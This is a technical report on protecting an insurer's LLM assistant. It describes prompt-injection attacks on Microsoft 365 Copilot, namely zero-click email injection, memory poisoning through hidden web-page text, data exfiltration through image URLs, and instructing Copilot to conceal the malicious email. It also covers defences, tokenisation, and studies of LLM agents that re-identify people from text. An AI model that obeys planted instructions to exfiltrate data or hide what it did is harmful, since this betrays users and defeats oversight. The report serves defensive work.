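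- **Saved files, fixed on 11 November.** Copilot could save a document with confidential data hidden in a link, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link.
- **Images, fixed on 15 November.** As in SearchLeak, Bing fetched an image and passed the data on.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same three dates. The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so the code path was open for at most 50 days after their report, and the image path for at least 87.

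The companies that found these flaws all sell security products. The team that found EchoLeak worked at Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and the same team found ReLeak. Aim Labs recommends its own protective software on its EchoLeak page, and Varonis offers a product demonstration below each of its reports. These companies have a commercial reason to make the flaws sound alarming, but the flaws were almost certainly real, because Microsoft fixed them.

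### How saved memory makes an attack last

Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. Memory poisoning means planting an instruction among these facts, so the attacker needs to get text to the model only once.

One attack in CoSnitch used hidden text on a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, the text could add an instruction to Copilot's memory for that user, while the summary looked normal. Varonis found that the instruction survived password changes and remained until the user deleted it. A saved instruction can't steal data unless the attacker has a way to send the data out, but it can stay in place until the attacker finds one. It can also bias answers. In one test, the researchers got Copilot to describe a known software flaw as harmless.

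Companies already use a milder form of hidden instruction for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 legitimate businesses, that tried to alter an assistant's memory. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

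A garage could put such a button on its website in the hope that adjusters' assistants would recommend the garage. Calder could turn off memory in the claims assistant, or have the software ask the adjuster before it saves anything.

### Detecting hidden instructions and training models to ignore them

Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of protection. One is Prompt Shields, which scans text for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. Another is Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it, for example by inserting a special character between the words.

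Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the model's normal work. But they tested it against a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can change the text when the first version fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting each attack to the defence. The defences included Spotlighting, several detectors, and models trained to ignore embedded instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

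An attacker who emails Calder would find this harder than the researchers did, because they could try many versions and see each result. The attacker can't see the assistant's answers and learns something only if data reaches his server. The 90% figure therefore shows that a well-equipped attacker can beat the defences, but it probably overstates how often a single email from a stranger would work.

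When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published success rates for repeated attacks. In a test with strong hidden instructions, the first attempt succeeded in 4.7% of cases, at least one of ten attempts in 33.6%, and at least one of 100 in 63.0%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so some of the test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, so even a 1% success rate per email would leave medical files poorly protected.

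Training has few drawbacks for users when it works well. A detector can cause them more trouble, because it may withhold legitimate mail. If Calder received 5,000 emails a day and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, the assistant would miss 50 genuine emails. Ravia also points out that detectors are hard to train, because good collections of real attacks are scarce and hidden instructions can take almost any form, tone or language.

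EchoLeak and ReLeak show that skilled researchers could get past Microsoft's detector in 2025 and again in 2026, but neither gives a success rate for the detector.

### Closing the ways out

A rule that blocks images from outside servers doesn't rely on the model to detect an attack, so an attacker can't defeat it by rewording the hidden text. This makes outbound controls more dependable than detection, as long as the company knows every route by which data can leave.

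The Copilot attacks show how difficult that is. Microsoft had restricted images to approved addresses, but some of those addresses belonged to services that would contact any other server on request. Varonis recommends checking approved lists for such services. It also recommends making an answer safe before the browser displays any of it, which would have stopped SearchLeak. New features can also create new ways to send data out, as happened when Copilot began saving files and running programs.

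Calder's assistant has a narrower job than Copilot. Adjusters don't need it to show images from the web, open web pages or run programs, so Calder could block all three and lose very little. Links to the company's own claim files could stay. If the assistant also sends letters, the software could restrict it to addresses already recorded in the claim, and an adjuster could approve each letter before it goes out. Approval is weaker than a block, because someone who approves 100 letters a day may stop reading them closely.

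Calder doesn't control the provider's systems. If they fetch a link in the background, as Microsoft's software did with saved files, a block on the adjuster's browser won't prevent it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from private data

Ravia sees EchoLeak as a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to confidential internal data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known design that enforces such a rule.

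CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program listing the steps to carry out. The second reads the documents and extracts information from them, but can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send the data somewhere the company's rules forbid.

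On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks such as handling email and making bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. However, the guarantee is only as good as the rules, which someone has to write. Tasks where the assistant must decide what to do from a document's text are also harder, because the first model plans the steps without reading the document.

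For a claimant's letter, Calder could use a simpler version. One model would read the letter with no access to anything else and return only a policy number, a date and an amount. A program would check that each had the right form and pass them to the main assistant. A policy number has no room for hidden instructions, although a dishonest claimant could still state a false amount. The adjuster could no longer ask the main assistant open questions about the letter, such as whether its account of the accident fits the garage's photographs.

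Microsoft's developer guidance advises companies to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine several kinds of defence. For a system that holds medical files, the fixed controls should come first, followed by detection and training to reduce the number of attacks that reach those controls.

### What the repeated repairs show

EchoLeak sent data out through an image request that a Microsoft Teams service passed on. A year later, SearchLeak did the same through Bing. Microsoft fixed that flaw in early June 2026, and within three months Cato had reported another image path through Bing. The repairs evidently closed particular routes but left the general weakness in place. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

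Besides the four attacks, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in March, that let an outsider obtain information by injecting commands for the AI. Varonis counts CoSnitch as the third Copilot flaw it found in 2026.

Repeated security fixes don't by themselves prove that a design is bad. Browsers receive them all the time, and people still use browsers safely. Each Copilot attack also had to combine several weaknesses, so Microsoft's layers of defence made the researchers' work harder. More researchers study Copilot because it is popular, so these counts are no evidence that it is less safe than competing assistants.

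The fix for injected database commands removed the cause wherever programmers applied it. No comparable fix exists for a model that reads instructions and data together, so Microsoft can only block each route as someone finds it, or limit what the assistant can read and do. Microsoft describes a "fundamental trade-off" between the benefit of connecting AI to a company's documents and the risk of exposing it to hidden instructions in them.

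Willison dates Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak to January 2025, and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fixes to May. For those four months or so, companies had to rely on nobody else finding the same flaw. Customers could not fix it sooner by installing an update, because Microsoft makes these repairs on its own servers. This also means that a repair protects every customer at once when it is ready.

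### What the lack of known victims shows

Nobody has reported a company that lost data through any of the four attacks. The best evidence concerns EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs the service and could check its own records for signs of the attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. The statements about CoSnitch and ReLeak are weaker evidence because they come from Varonis and Cato, which can't see most of Microsoft's customers and could have missed an attack.

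A victim might not notice either. The adjuster in the example sees an ordinary answer, perhaps with a missing image. The EchoLeak researchers could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email that caused the leak. In CoSnitch, the outgoing request looked the same as when Copilot opened any other page, and Varonis writes that the change to memory left no entry in the logs that security software checks.

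Still, these attacks were probably not widespread. Thousands of thefts by email would probably have left traces such as ransom demands or stolen files for sale. Criminals also have cheaper methods that work well, such as exploiting ordinary software flaws. Careful thefts from a few chosen companies would be much harder to rule out.

The advertisers Microsoft found suggest how this could change. They used free, ready-made tools to put hidden requests behind their buttons. Microsoft found them within two months because they used recognisable phrases in links that its software could scan. An attacker after medical files would have good reason to avoid such phrases and links. Calder could improve its chances of noticing an attack like this by logging which passages the assistant retrieves and every outside address it contacts. It could then investigate any answer that used a stranger's email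 and led to a request outside the company.

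## How tokenisation replaces sensitive values before the model sees them

Tokenisation software replaces each sensitive value, such as a name or account number, with a substitute token before the text reaches the model. It can put the real values back into the model's answer afterwards. Most of the defences so far leave the sensitive values in the text and control who can read it or where it can go.

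### From payment cards to prompts

Tokenisation became common among shops that wanted to avoid storing card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council (2011), which sets security rules for card payments, published guidelines on it in August 2011. *Payment Card Industry Council Releases Guidance on Protecting Card Information through Tokenization* (Ratner, 2011) describes the basic design, in which the shop gets a surrogate number and the real card number stays in a vault, a protected table that matches the two.

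SecurityWeek's *PCI Security Standards Council Releases Tokenization Product Guidelines* describes the token as randomly generated, so the card number cannot be calculated from it. A thief who steals the shop's records also needs the vault to recover the card numbers. In iTnews' *PCI Council issues tokenization guidance*, Bob Russo, the council's general manager, said that to fall outside the card rules, a token must be "unusable if it, or any system it resides on, is compromised".

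Securosis' *Tokenization Guidance* points out that the rules still cover the tokenisation server and any shop that can retrieve the real numbers. The same reasoning applies to Calder, because tokenisation can keep account numbers from the model's provider, but an intruder who reaches Calder's vault gets all of them.

Prompts are harder to protect than card payments. In a payment system, the card number is in a known field, but in a prompt, software has to find the sensitive values in an adjuster's ordinary sentences. The model then has to do useful work with the altered text, and the software has to restore the real values in the model's newly written reply.

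### Ways to replace a value

The table shows what a model might receive instead of "Maria Keller, 60417725", an invented claimant and her bank account number.

| Method | What the model receives | How Calder restores the value |
|---|---|---|
| Random token with a vault | QX748KD, TR290LM | Looks it up in the vault |
| Format-preserving encryption | Anna Moreau, 19384406 | Decrypts it with a key |
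| Realistic surrogate | Ruth Palmer, 83150642 | Looks it up in a table |
| Numbered label | [NAME_1], [ACCOUNT_1] | Looks it up in a table |
| Redaction | [REMOVED], [REMOVED] | Can't restore it from the text |

Format-preserving encryption is the main "vaultless" method. It computes the substitute token from the real value and a secret key, so the company has to protect only the key.

Replacing a sensitive value with a realistic surrogate, such as an invented name, keeps the sentence natural. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared surrogates with plain labels such as [PERSON] on about 1,100 invented queries. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the original queries, the versions with surrogates scored 94.85% and those with labels 81.59%. A higher score is to be expected, since an invented name resembles a real one more than a label does. The test also compared only the queries,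 so it doesn't show that surrogates lead to better answers.

If labels have no numbers, two people in the same claim both become [PERSON] and the model can't tell who hit whom. Numbered labels solve this and also make mistakes easier to spot, since an adjuster will notice [NAME_1] in a finished letter but may overlook an invented name.

### Format-preserving encryption and the NIST standard

Ordinary encryption can produce a result that doesn't fit the original field. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), a draft NIST standard, gives the example of a US Social Security number, which has nine digits. Ordinary encryption could turn it into a number too long for a nine-digit field.

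FF1, the method in the draft, returns the same number of digits as it receives. It splits the digits into two parts and uses the key and one part to calculate a change to the other. The parts then swap roles, and the process repeats for several rounds. Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards to recover the original digits.

*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016) approved two methods, FF1 and FF3. Researchers later found weaknesses in FF3, and NIST proposed a repaired version in 2019. Another researcher then found a flaw that affected both FF3 and the repair but not FF1, so NIST's second draft, from February 2025, drops FF3 altogether. Public comments on the draft closed that April, but in spring 2026 NIST's website still listed the 2016 version as final, so FF3 remained formally approved. A company choosing a method now should use FF1.

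In *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025), Ericsson objects that this leaves only one approved method and asks NIST to hold a competition to find new ones.

The draft also requires at least one million possible values, because having too few makes attacks practical. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values. A date of birth has far too few, since a century contains only about 36,500 dates. An attacker making 1,000 random guesses would have about a 3% chance of finding the right date, compared with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a nine-digit number.

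### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose an adjuster wants the assistant to write to Maria Keller. Calder replaces names and account numbers with realistic surrogates but leaves the payment amount unchanged.

| Step | Text | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Tell **Maria Keller** that we will pay £2,340 for her water damage into account **60417725**. | Calder |
| Replace | Tell Ruth Palmer that we will pay £2,340 for her water damage into account 83150642. | Calder |
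| Send | Tell Ruth Palmer that we will pay £2,340 for her water damage into account 83150642. | Provider |
| Receive | Dear Ruth Palmer, We will pay £2,340 into account 83150642 for the water damage to your home. | Calder |
| Restore | Dear Maria Keller, We will pay £2,340 into account 60417725 for the water damage to your home. | Calder |

The table that links the real and invented values never leaves Calder. The provider still learns that one of Calder's customers had water damage and will receive £2,340. If the detection step had missed the name, the provider would have learned it too.

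If the adjuster then asks for a friendlier version, the chat history goes to the provider again. A system that replaced values only in the newest message would send Maria Keller's name with this second request. Jathanna's system avoids this by keeping two copies of the conversation, one with the real values for the user's screen and one with only surrogates for the provider.

### Prϵϵmpt: encrypting some values and adding noise to others

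*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitive values differently according to whether the model's answer depends on the actual value. A model can write a letter using an invented account number, but an invented age could make its answer to a question about pensions wrong.

The system first labels each sensitive value with its type. The type depends on context, since the number 53 may be an age in one sentence and a house number in another. The system then applies format-preserving encryption to names, account numbers and similar values, because the model needs only their form. It makes a small random change to ages, salaries and other numbers the model has to reason about.

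Encrypting a name takes an extra step. The program finds the first name and surname in two lists of 1,000 each, combines their positions into a six-digit number, and encrypts that number. The result points to a different name. If a name isn't on the lists, the program replaces a listed name with it. The published code uses FF3, so a company would need to replace that part.

For numbers, the system uses metric differential privacy, a relative of the method that limits what a model learns from one training record. Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, explain the difference from the usual local version, in which each person's data is randomised before it leaves their hands. The local version has to make every pair of possible values hard to tell apart, so an age of 20 must look much like an age of 80. That takes so much noise that the number becomes useless. The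 metric version protects close values more than distant ones. A random procedure M meets the definition if, for any two values x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here d is the distance between the values, and a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, any output is at most 2.7 times as likely for a person aged 50 as for one aged 51. For ages 50 and 70, the limit is a factor of about 485 million, which gives effectively no protection. The provider can therefore tell someone's approximate age but not their exact age.

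Prϵϵmpt picks each replacement number i with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2), so numbers closer to the true value x are more likely. For an age of 50 and ε = 1, the replacement is exactly 50 about 24% of the time and within five years of it about 94% of the time.

The system divides ε equally among such numbers in a prompt. With four of them, each gets 0.25, and the replacement age falls within five years of the real age only about half the time. But every new prompt gets a fresh ε, and Edemacu and Wu note that privacy loss accumulates when the same data is released repeatedly. If adjusters sent the same claimant's age in ten separate prompts, a provider that could link the prompts could average the ten replacements and usually get within about a year of the real age.

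### What the guarantee covers

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy using a game. An attacker writes two prompts, the system picks one at random and returns its protected version, and the attacker guesses which prompt was picked. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right.

A leakage function, written L, lists everything about a prompt that its protected version reveals. For the prompt "My age is 26", redaction leaks "My age is []". Encryption may also leak the length of the hidden value. The attacker may use only pairs of prompts with the same leakage, L(ρ₀) = L(ρ₁), because otherwise the attacker could immediately tell from the surrounding words which prompt had been protected.

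For encrypted values, the attacker's advantage is close to zero as long as the encryption is sound. For numbers, the paper gives a limit of e^(lε), where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. This limit is no use, because e^(lε) is never below 1 and an advantage can't exceed 1. The definition of metric differential privacy implies a useful limit of (e^(lε) − 1) / (e^(lε) + 1). For a single age with ε = 1, this limit is 46% when the two ages are one year apart and about 99% when they are five years apart.

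Both prompts in the game contain the same ordinary words, so the guarantee does not cover what those words reveal. The paper acknowledges this limit with the example of a prompt about a neighbour's abusive marriage, in which no single word is sensitive. At Calder, a doctor's report could describe the injuries of the only dentist in a village. Prϵϵmpt would replace the dentist's name and leave the rest, so anyone from the village could work out who it was.

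### Results by task

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Prϵϵmpt on four kinds of task. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Task | Values replaced | With Prϵϵmpt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences from English to German | Names | 0.278 (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 1) | 0.287 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | Details in invented card and order records | 100% correct | Not reported |
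| Answering questions about story summaries | Characters' names | 0.934 similarity to the answers from unaltered text | 1 by definition |
| Calculating from financial reports | All numbers except years | 4.1% median error at ε = 1 | 0% median error |

The translation scores hardly changed, but they are a poor test of whether numbers are correct. The system adds random noise to ages and can't remove it afterwards, so a translated medical report could give the wrong age and still score well. The researchers also looked up the replaced names and amounts in the translations directly instead of having the software detect them, which makes restoration easier than it would be in practice.

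The 100% result covers only the last step of RAG. The researchers gave the model the right passages together with the question, so they didn't test whether a search could still find those passages after replacement. They also used the same token for a given value in both the question and the passages, which a company's system would have to do too.

In a smaller test of 31 factual questions, the model answered all of them correctly when the values were replaced using format-preserving encryption. It answered 71% correctly when random strings replaced the values, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as a four-digit postcode instead of a five-digit one. The differences amount to only nine and seven questions, but they support the decision to preserve the format.

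The "long" documents averaged 534 words, about a page. The score of 0.934 is still good, since unrelated answers scored about 0.146 and answers with the encrypted names left in scored 0.523. Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 did somewhat worse, scoring 0.849 and 0.839.

On the financial reports, the median error rose from 2.4% at ε = 2 to 40% at ε = 0.1, where privacy is stronger. An error of a few per cent may be acceptable in general advice about savings, but not in a letter that tells a claimant what Calder will pay.

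### The same substitute token or a new one each time

If Hill Garage gets the same substitute token in every document, the assistant can still find all of its invoices and connect them with a claim. But the provider can also see that one business appears in hundreds of claims. If one careless prompt reveals the garage's name, the provider can identify it in every other claim.

Dworkin and Mouha describe the same problem with card numbers. Suppose a company encrypts only the middle six digits of 100 million cards. Those digits have a million possible values, so about 100 cards share each one. If all 100 get the same encrypted digits, anyone who learns the middle digits of one card also knows them for the other 99.

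Their remedy is a tweak, an extra input to the encryption that doesn't have to be secret. If the other ten digits serve as the tweak, the 100 cards almost certainly get different results. Calder could use the claim number as a tweak, giving the garage one token within a claim and different tokens in other claims. The assistant could then follow a single case but not search for the garage across cases.

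Using a new substitute token for a value in every document hides the most information, but also makes the data hardest to use. A search for the garage would find nothing, and an analyst couldn't match its invoices with its bank records.

### Calculations on replaced values

Encryption does not preserve the size of a number. If invoices for £1,200 and £800 become £5,731 and £3,096, the model will add them up to £8,827. The restore step can't turn that into £2,000, because the total was never in the original text. With Prϵϵmpt's random noise, the total would be roughly right. For an exact total, software inside Calder has to add up the real figures.

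Adding noise to related numbers separately can also make them inconsistent. For example, a monthly salary of £1,000 and an annual salary of £12,000 could become £1,040 and £11,900. Prϵϵmpt lets the user specify that the annual figure is 12 times the monthly one, then adds noise only to the monthly figure and calculates the annual one from the result. The researchers haven't yet automated this, and they don't have a general method for less obvious links, such as the one between a city and its country.

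### When the restore step fails

The restore step in the earlier example works because the model copied "Ruth Palmer" and the account number exactly. Jathanna's system first looks for the surrogate's exact text. If the full name doesn't appear, it looks for parts of it, such as the surname, and finally for similar text.

The program makes the second attempt only for names that the first one didn't find. Otherwise, after restoring "Ashley Wise", it might also change "Ashley County". But if the model writes "Ruth Palmer" above the address and "Dear Ms Palmer" below it, the program restores only the full name, and Maria Keller gets a letter that calls her Ms Palmer. Jathanna reports that no surrogates remained in the answers to 1,124 test queries, but the test counted a name as restored once the program had found it in full, so it could miss this error.

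A model may also shorten a substitute token, for example by writing "the account ending in 0642", and those four digits may not be enough to find the right entry. If the surrogate for Maria is a man's name, the restored letter may begin "Dear Mr Keller". Prϵϵmpt sometimes produces odd values, such as 7728491.89 for 6.07, which its detection software then has trouble recognising as amounts of money.

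Prϵϵmpt can also alter values that it never replaced. If the model adds a helpline's phone number to a letter, Prϵϵmpt may decrypt it like any other phone number and produce a wrong one. Users can prevent this by giving Prϵϵmpt the original prompt, so that it restores only values that appeared there.

### Protecting the vault or the key

A vault puts the values a thief most wants in one place. Jathanna's system stores each conversation's table on the user's device, encrypted with a separate key. This helps if someone steals the laptop, but not if an attacker controls the running computer and can read the key from its memory.

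Prϵϵmpt stores only one key per user, not a table. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a table would grow with every prompt and make it harder to honour people's right to have their data deleted. But to restore names outside its lists, the program seems to need the altered list as well as the key.

A vault also helps when a claimant asks Calder to erase her data. Calder can delete her rows, and nobody can then turn her random tokens back into the original values, even where copies of the tokens remain. A shared encryption key can't be used to erase one person's data this way, and a thief who gets the key can read every value encrypted with it.

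### Where to put tokenisation

Calder could replace values at three points, and each protects different copies of a claimant's data.

| Where | What it protects | Where real values remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | The training file and the model's weights | The index, prompts and logs |
| Before indexing | The index, the embeddings and the passages sent to the provider | The original mailbox, the questions that adjusters type, and the fine-tuned model |
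| At the prompt | The text that reaches the provider and its logs | The index, the training data and the adjuster's screen |

Replacing sensitive values before fine-tuning stops the model from memorising data such as real account numbers. The model may memorise the substitute tokens instead, which is harmless unless someone who extracts a token can also recover the original value from it. Labels or one-off surrogates are therefore safer here than encryption with a key that other systems use.

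Jathanna's system replaces sensitive values in documents before indexing them, so an intruder who inverts the embeddings recovers only invented names. It also replaces the values in each question before the search. Adjusters can search by name only if the name gets the same substitute token in the question as in the documents.

The restore step needs its own permission check. If the software restores names for anyone who asks, an adjuster who retrieves the fraud investigator's message will see the real name of the garage, just as she would have without tokenisation.

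Replacing Maria Keller's account number with a token before the prompt reached the provider would have kept the number out of the provider's logs, including any that a court ordered the provider to preserve. It would not have stopped a browser extension from copying the number as the adjuster typed it.

Tokenisation can also fail against the hidden instructions that make an assistant send data out in an image's web address. The model would put only the substitute token in the address. But if Calder's software replaces every token in the answer with the real value before the browser displays it, the address will contain the real account number, and the browser will send it to the attacker. The restore step should not replace tokens inside web addresses.

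## How well tokenisation and redaction work when tested

In the example of Maria Keller's payment, the software found her name and account number, and the letter came back correct, but real text is harder to handle. Researchers test whether software finds the sensitive values, whether someone can still identify the person from the remaining text, and whether the text is still useful to a model. A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

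### Why finding most of the values is not enough

Detection software usually scores well. Jathanna's system found 99% of the values in about 1,100 invented queries, and Presidio, Microsoft's free detection tool, found 93%. These figures cover the 11 types of value that both can detect. Jathanna chose some of the system's settings using the same queries, so the 99% is probably a little too high.

Jathanna also reports that no real value reached the provider. This can be true even though the system missed some values, because the leak test checked only for complete values, so a message that still contained someone's surname would have passed.

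*Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) describes another free tool that removes personal details before text reaches a model. Its best detection models scored 0.94 on German emails and 0.95 on German legal documents, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed details and false alarms. They did worse on clinical text, where they had far fewer labelled examples to learn from.

A tool's recall, the share of sensitive values it finds, can mislead because it counts every value equally. If a letter gives a claimant's name, phone number, date of birth, sex and home village, which has 2,000 residents, all five count the same, however much each one helps to identify the claimant.

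| What the tool removes | Recall | What it leaves | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, sex, village | 80% | Phone number | 1 |
| Name, phone number, sex | 60% | Date of birth, village | Probably 1 |
| Name, phone number, date of birth | 60% | Sex, village | About 1,000 |

The claimant can still be identified after redaction by the tool with the highest recall. The other two tools have the same recall as each other, but only one of them prevents her from being identified. A date of birth is so revealing because there are about 30,000 possible dates and only 2,000 villagers, so few of them share one.

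*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One tool masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, which can identify a person on their own. A language model could still work out about two-thirds of the personal facts, such as people's nationality or occupation. Many of these facts are harmless alone, so this doesn't mean the model could identify two-thirds of the people. The judgments are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining.

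The study also found that people other than the main subject can get less protection. One method rewrites a text to hide facts about a single chosen person. In the test with the largest gap, it protected 47% of the facts about the person who brought the case but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the court judgment. The pattern reversed on short online posts. Calder's claim files are more like the judgments, since they describe other drivers, witnesses and doctors as well as the claimant.

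### Identifying people from the remaining text

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced recall with an estimate of how many people fit the remaining details. They took 100 records from US census data and chose five traits from each, such as date of birth, state, race or occupation. For most tests, they also added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or address. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote each person's details into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting.

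The texts came in three versions. One stated the details plainly, and another used unusual forms, such as slang, odd formatting or partly masked numbers. The third only implied the traits and contained no direct identifiers.

Twelve tools processed the texts, and GPT-4.1 then acted as the attacker and guessed the missing details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier, or if fewer than five people in the US were likely to share the traits it guessed correctly. The table gives the share of people re-identified.

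| Tool | Plain | Unusual forms | Implied only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure language service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub (a free tool) | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Most tools barely helped when the text only implied the traits. One scored 37%, worse than leaving the text alone, but with 100 texts a difference of a few points may be chance.

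Azure left the fewest people identifiable, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Krčo and colleagues conclude that tools built on language models handle unusual forms better than those using named entity recognition, an older technique for labelling names, places and dates. Their results support this for direct identifiers but not for overall risk, which averaged 67% for the five language-model tools and 68% for the six older ones.

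A more elaborate method has one model rewrite the text repeatedly while another tries to identify the person. Given the exact list of details to hide, this method left only 2% of people identifiable from plainly written text, compared with 56% when it used Presidio's standard list. Calder could list account numbers and dates of birth in advance, but not every unusual fact that might identify a claimant.

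These rates are high because the researchers deliberately kept only records whose five traits gave an attacker more than a 90% chance of picking the right person. The 44% is therefore not an estimate for Calder's customers. But a claim file can easily contain more than five traits, and extra details raise the risk. In a separate test with nine plainly stated traits and no direct identifier, Presidio left 60% of people identifiable.

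The language of the text matters too. On a smaller set of plainly written texts, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1 left 24% to 26% identifiable in all three languages.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, repeated the test with Malaysian names, identity numbers and census data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, left 23–29% of people identifiable in both Malaysian English and Malay, averaged over plain and unusual forms. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 18% identifiable in plainly written Malaysian English, but 59% when the forms were unusual. In Malay, Presidio deleted so much that the remaining text scored only 0.17 for overlap with the original, where 1 means unchanged, yet 40% of people were still identifiable. Before buying a tool, Calder should try it on its own letters,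 including those with badly typed policy numbers.

### Recovering a value from its substitute

An attacker may want to recover the original values. Jathanna gave Claude Haiku 100 messages in which the software had replaced 196 values, told it which types of value were missing and asked it to recover them. It recovered none when the replacements were realistic surrogates and three, or 1.53%, when they were plain labels. The three were one person's name and two places.

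All three recoveries came from text with labels. Jathanna suggests that labels help the attacker by showing where to look, which is plausible, but three recoveries are too few to show it. If both methods were equally safe, all three would still come from text with labels about one time in eight.

A better reason to trust surrogates is that the program picks them at random. Like random tokens and numbered labels, they contain no information about the real values, so no model can recover those values from the surrogates alone. But the rest of the message can still identify the person, for example by describing them as the only dentist in a village.

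### Attackers that search the web

In October 2026, Wen and Li tested this kind of attack in *AGENTDOXX*. They had an AI model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. They then removed the names and instructed 15 combinations of models and settings to identify each person.

The five best combinations identified 47–48% of the people and took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average. Blocking web search would not have stopped them all, because three open models identified 15–28% without it, using what they had memorised in pretraining. The attackers' confidence was also a fairly good indicator of accuracy. For the six strongest, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so a criminal could automatically discard most of the wrong guesses.

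The researchers then tried several protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attackers had already identified. The table shows the average share of people each attacker identified.

| Protection | Average identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes the passages most useful to attackers | 35.1% |
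| False details replace the true ones | 34.2% |
| Instructions tell the attacker not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After Presidio masked the data, the strongest attacker, the open model Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the people. Wen and Li give the same figure for the share identified by at least one attacker. The two figures would match only if the other 11 attackers identified no one whom Kimi K3 missed, so the true combined share may be higher.

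The redaction tool Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. It left job descriptions, projects and dates in place, and the combination often matched only one person. False details protected identities better, but some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. Instructing a model not to identify anyone gives no protection against an attacker who runs an open model without that instruction.

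These people had all published information about themselves, and attackers could already solve all 143 interviews. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could identify a typical claimant.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) used real interviews from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic had released with the names removed. An earlier attack on the set had found verifiable matches for 53 interviews, or about 4%. That is far below the 48% for people recruited through Reddit, though some correct matches may have lacked enough evidence to verify.

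The researchers applied different protections to the 53 interviews and attacked them again with three models that could search the web. They also measured how much another model could still recover about the interviewees' backgrounds and views.

| Protection | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| A model rewrites the text once, with a brief instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
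| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the study's own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Heavy random word replacement | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first has a model search the web to find which details in an interview could identify the person. It then masks the risky passages, produces several possible replacements and tests each for privacy and lost information. Choosing the details separately for each interview improved privacy the most. A version of AURA that used a fixed list of eight personal attributes left between 3 and 14 people identifiable.

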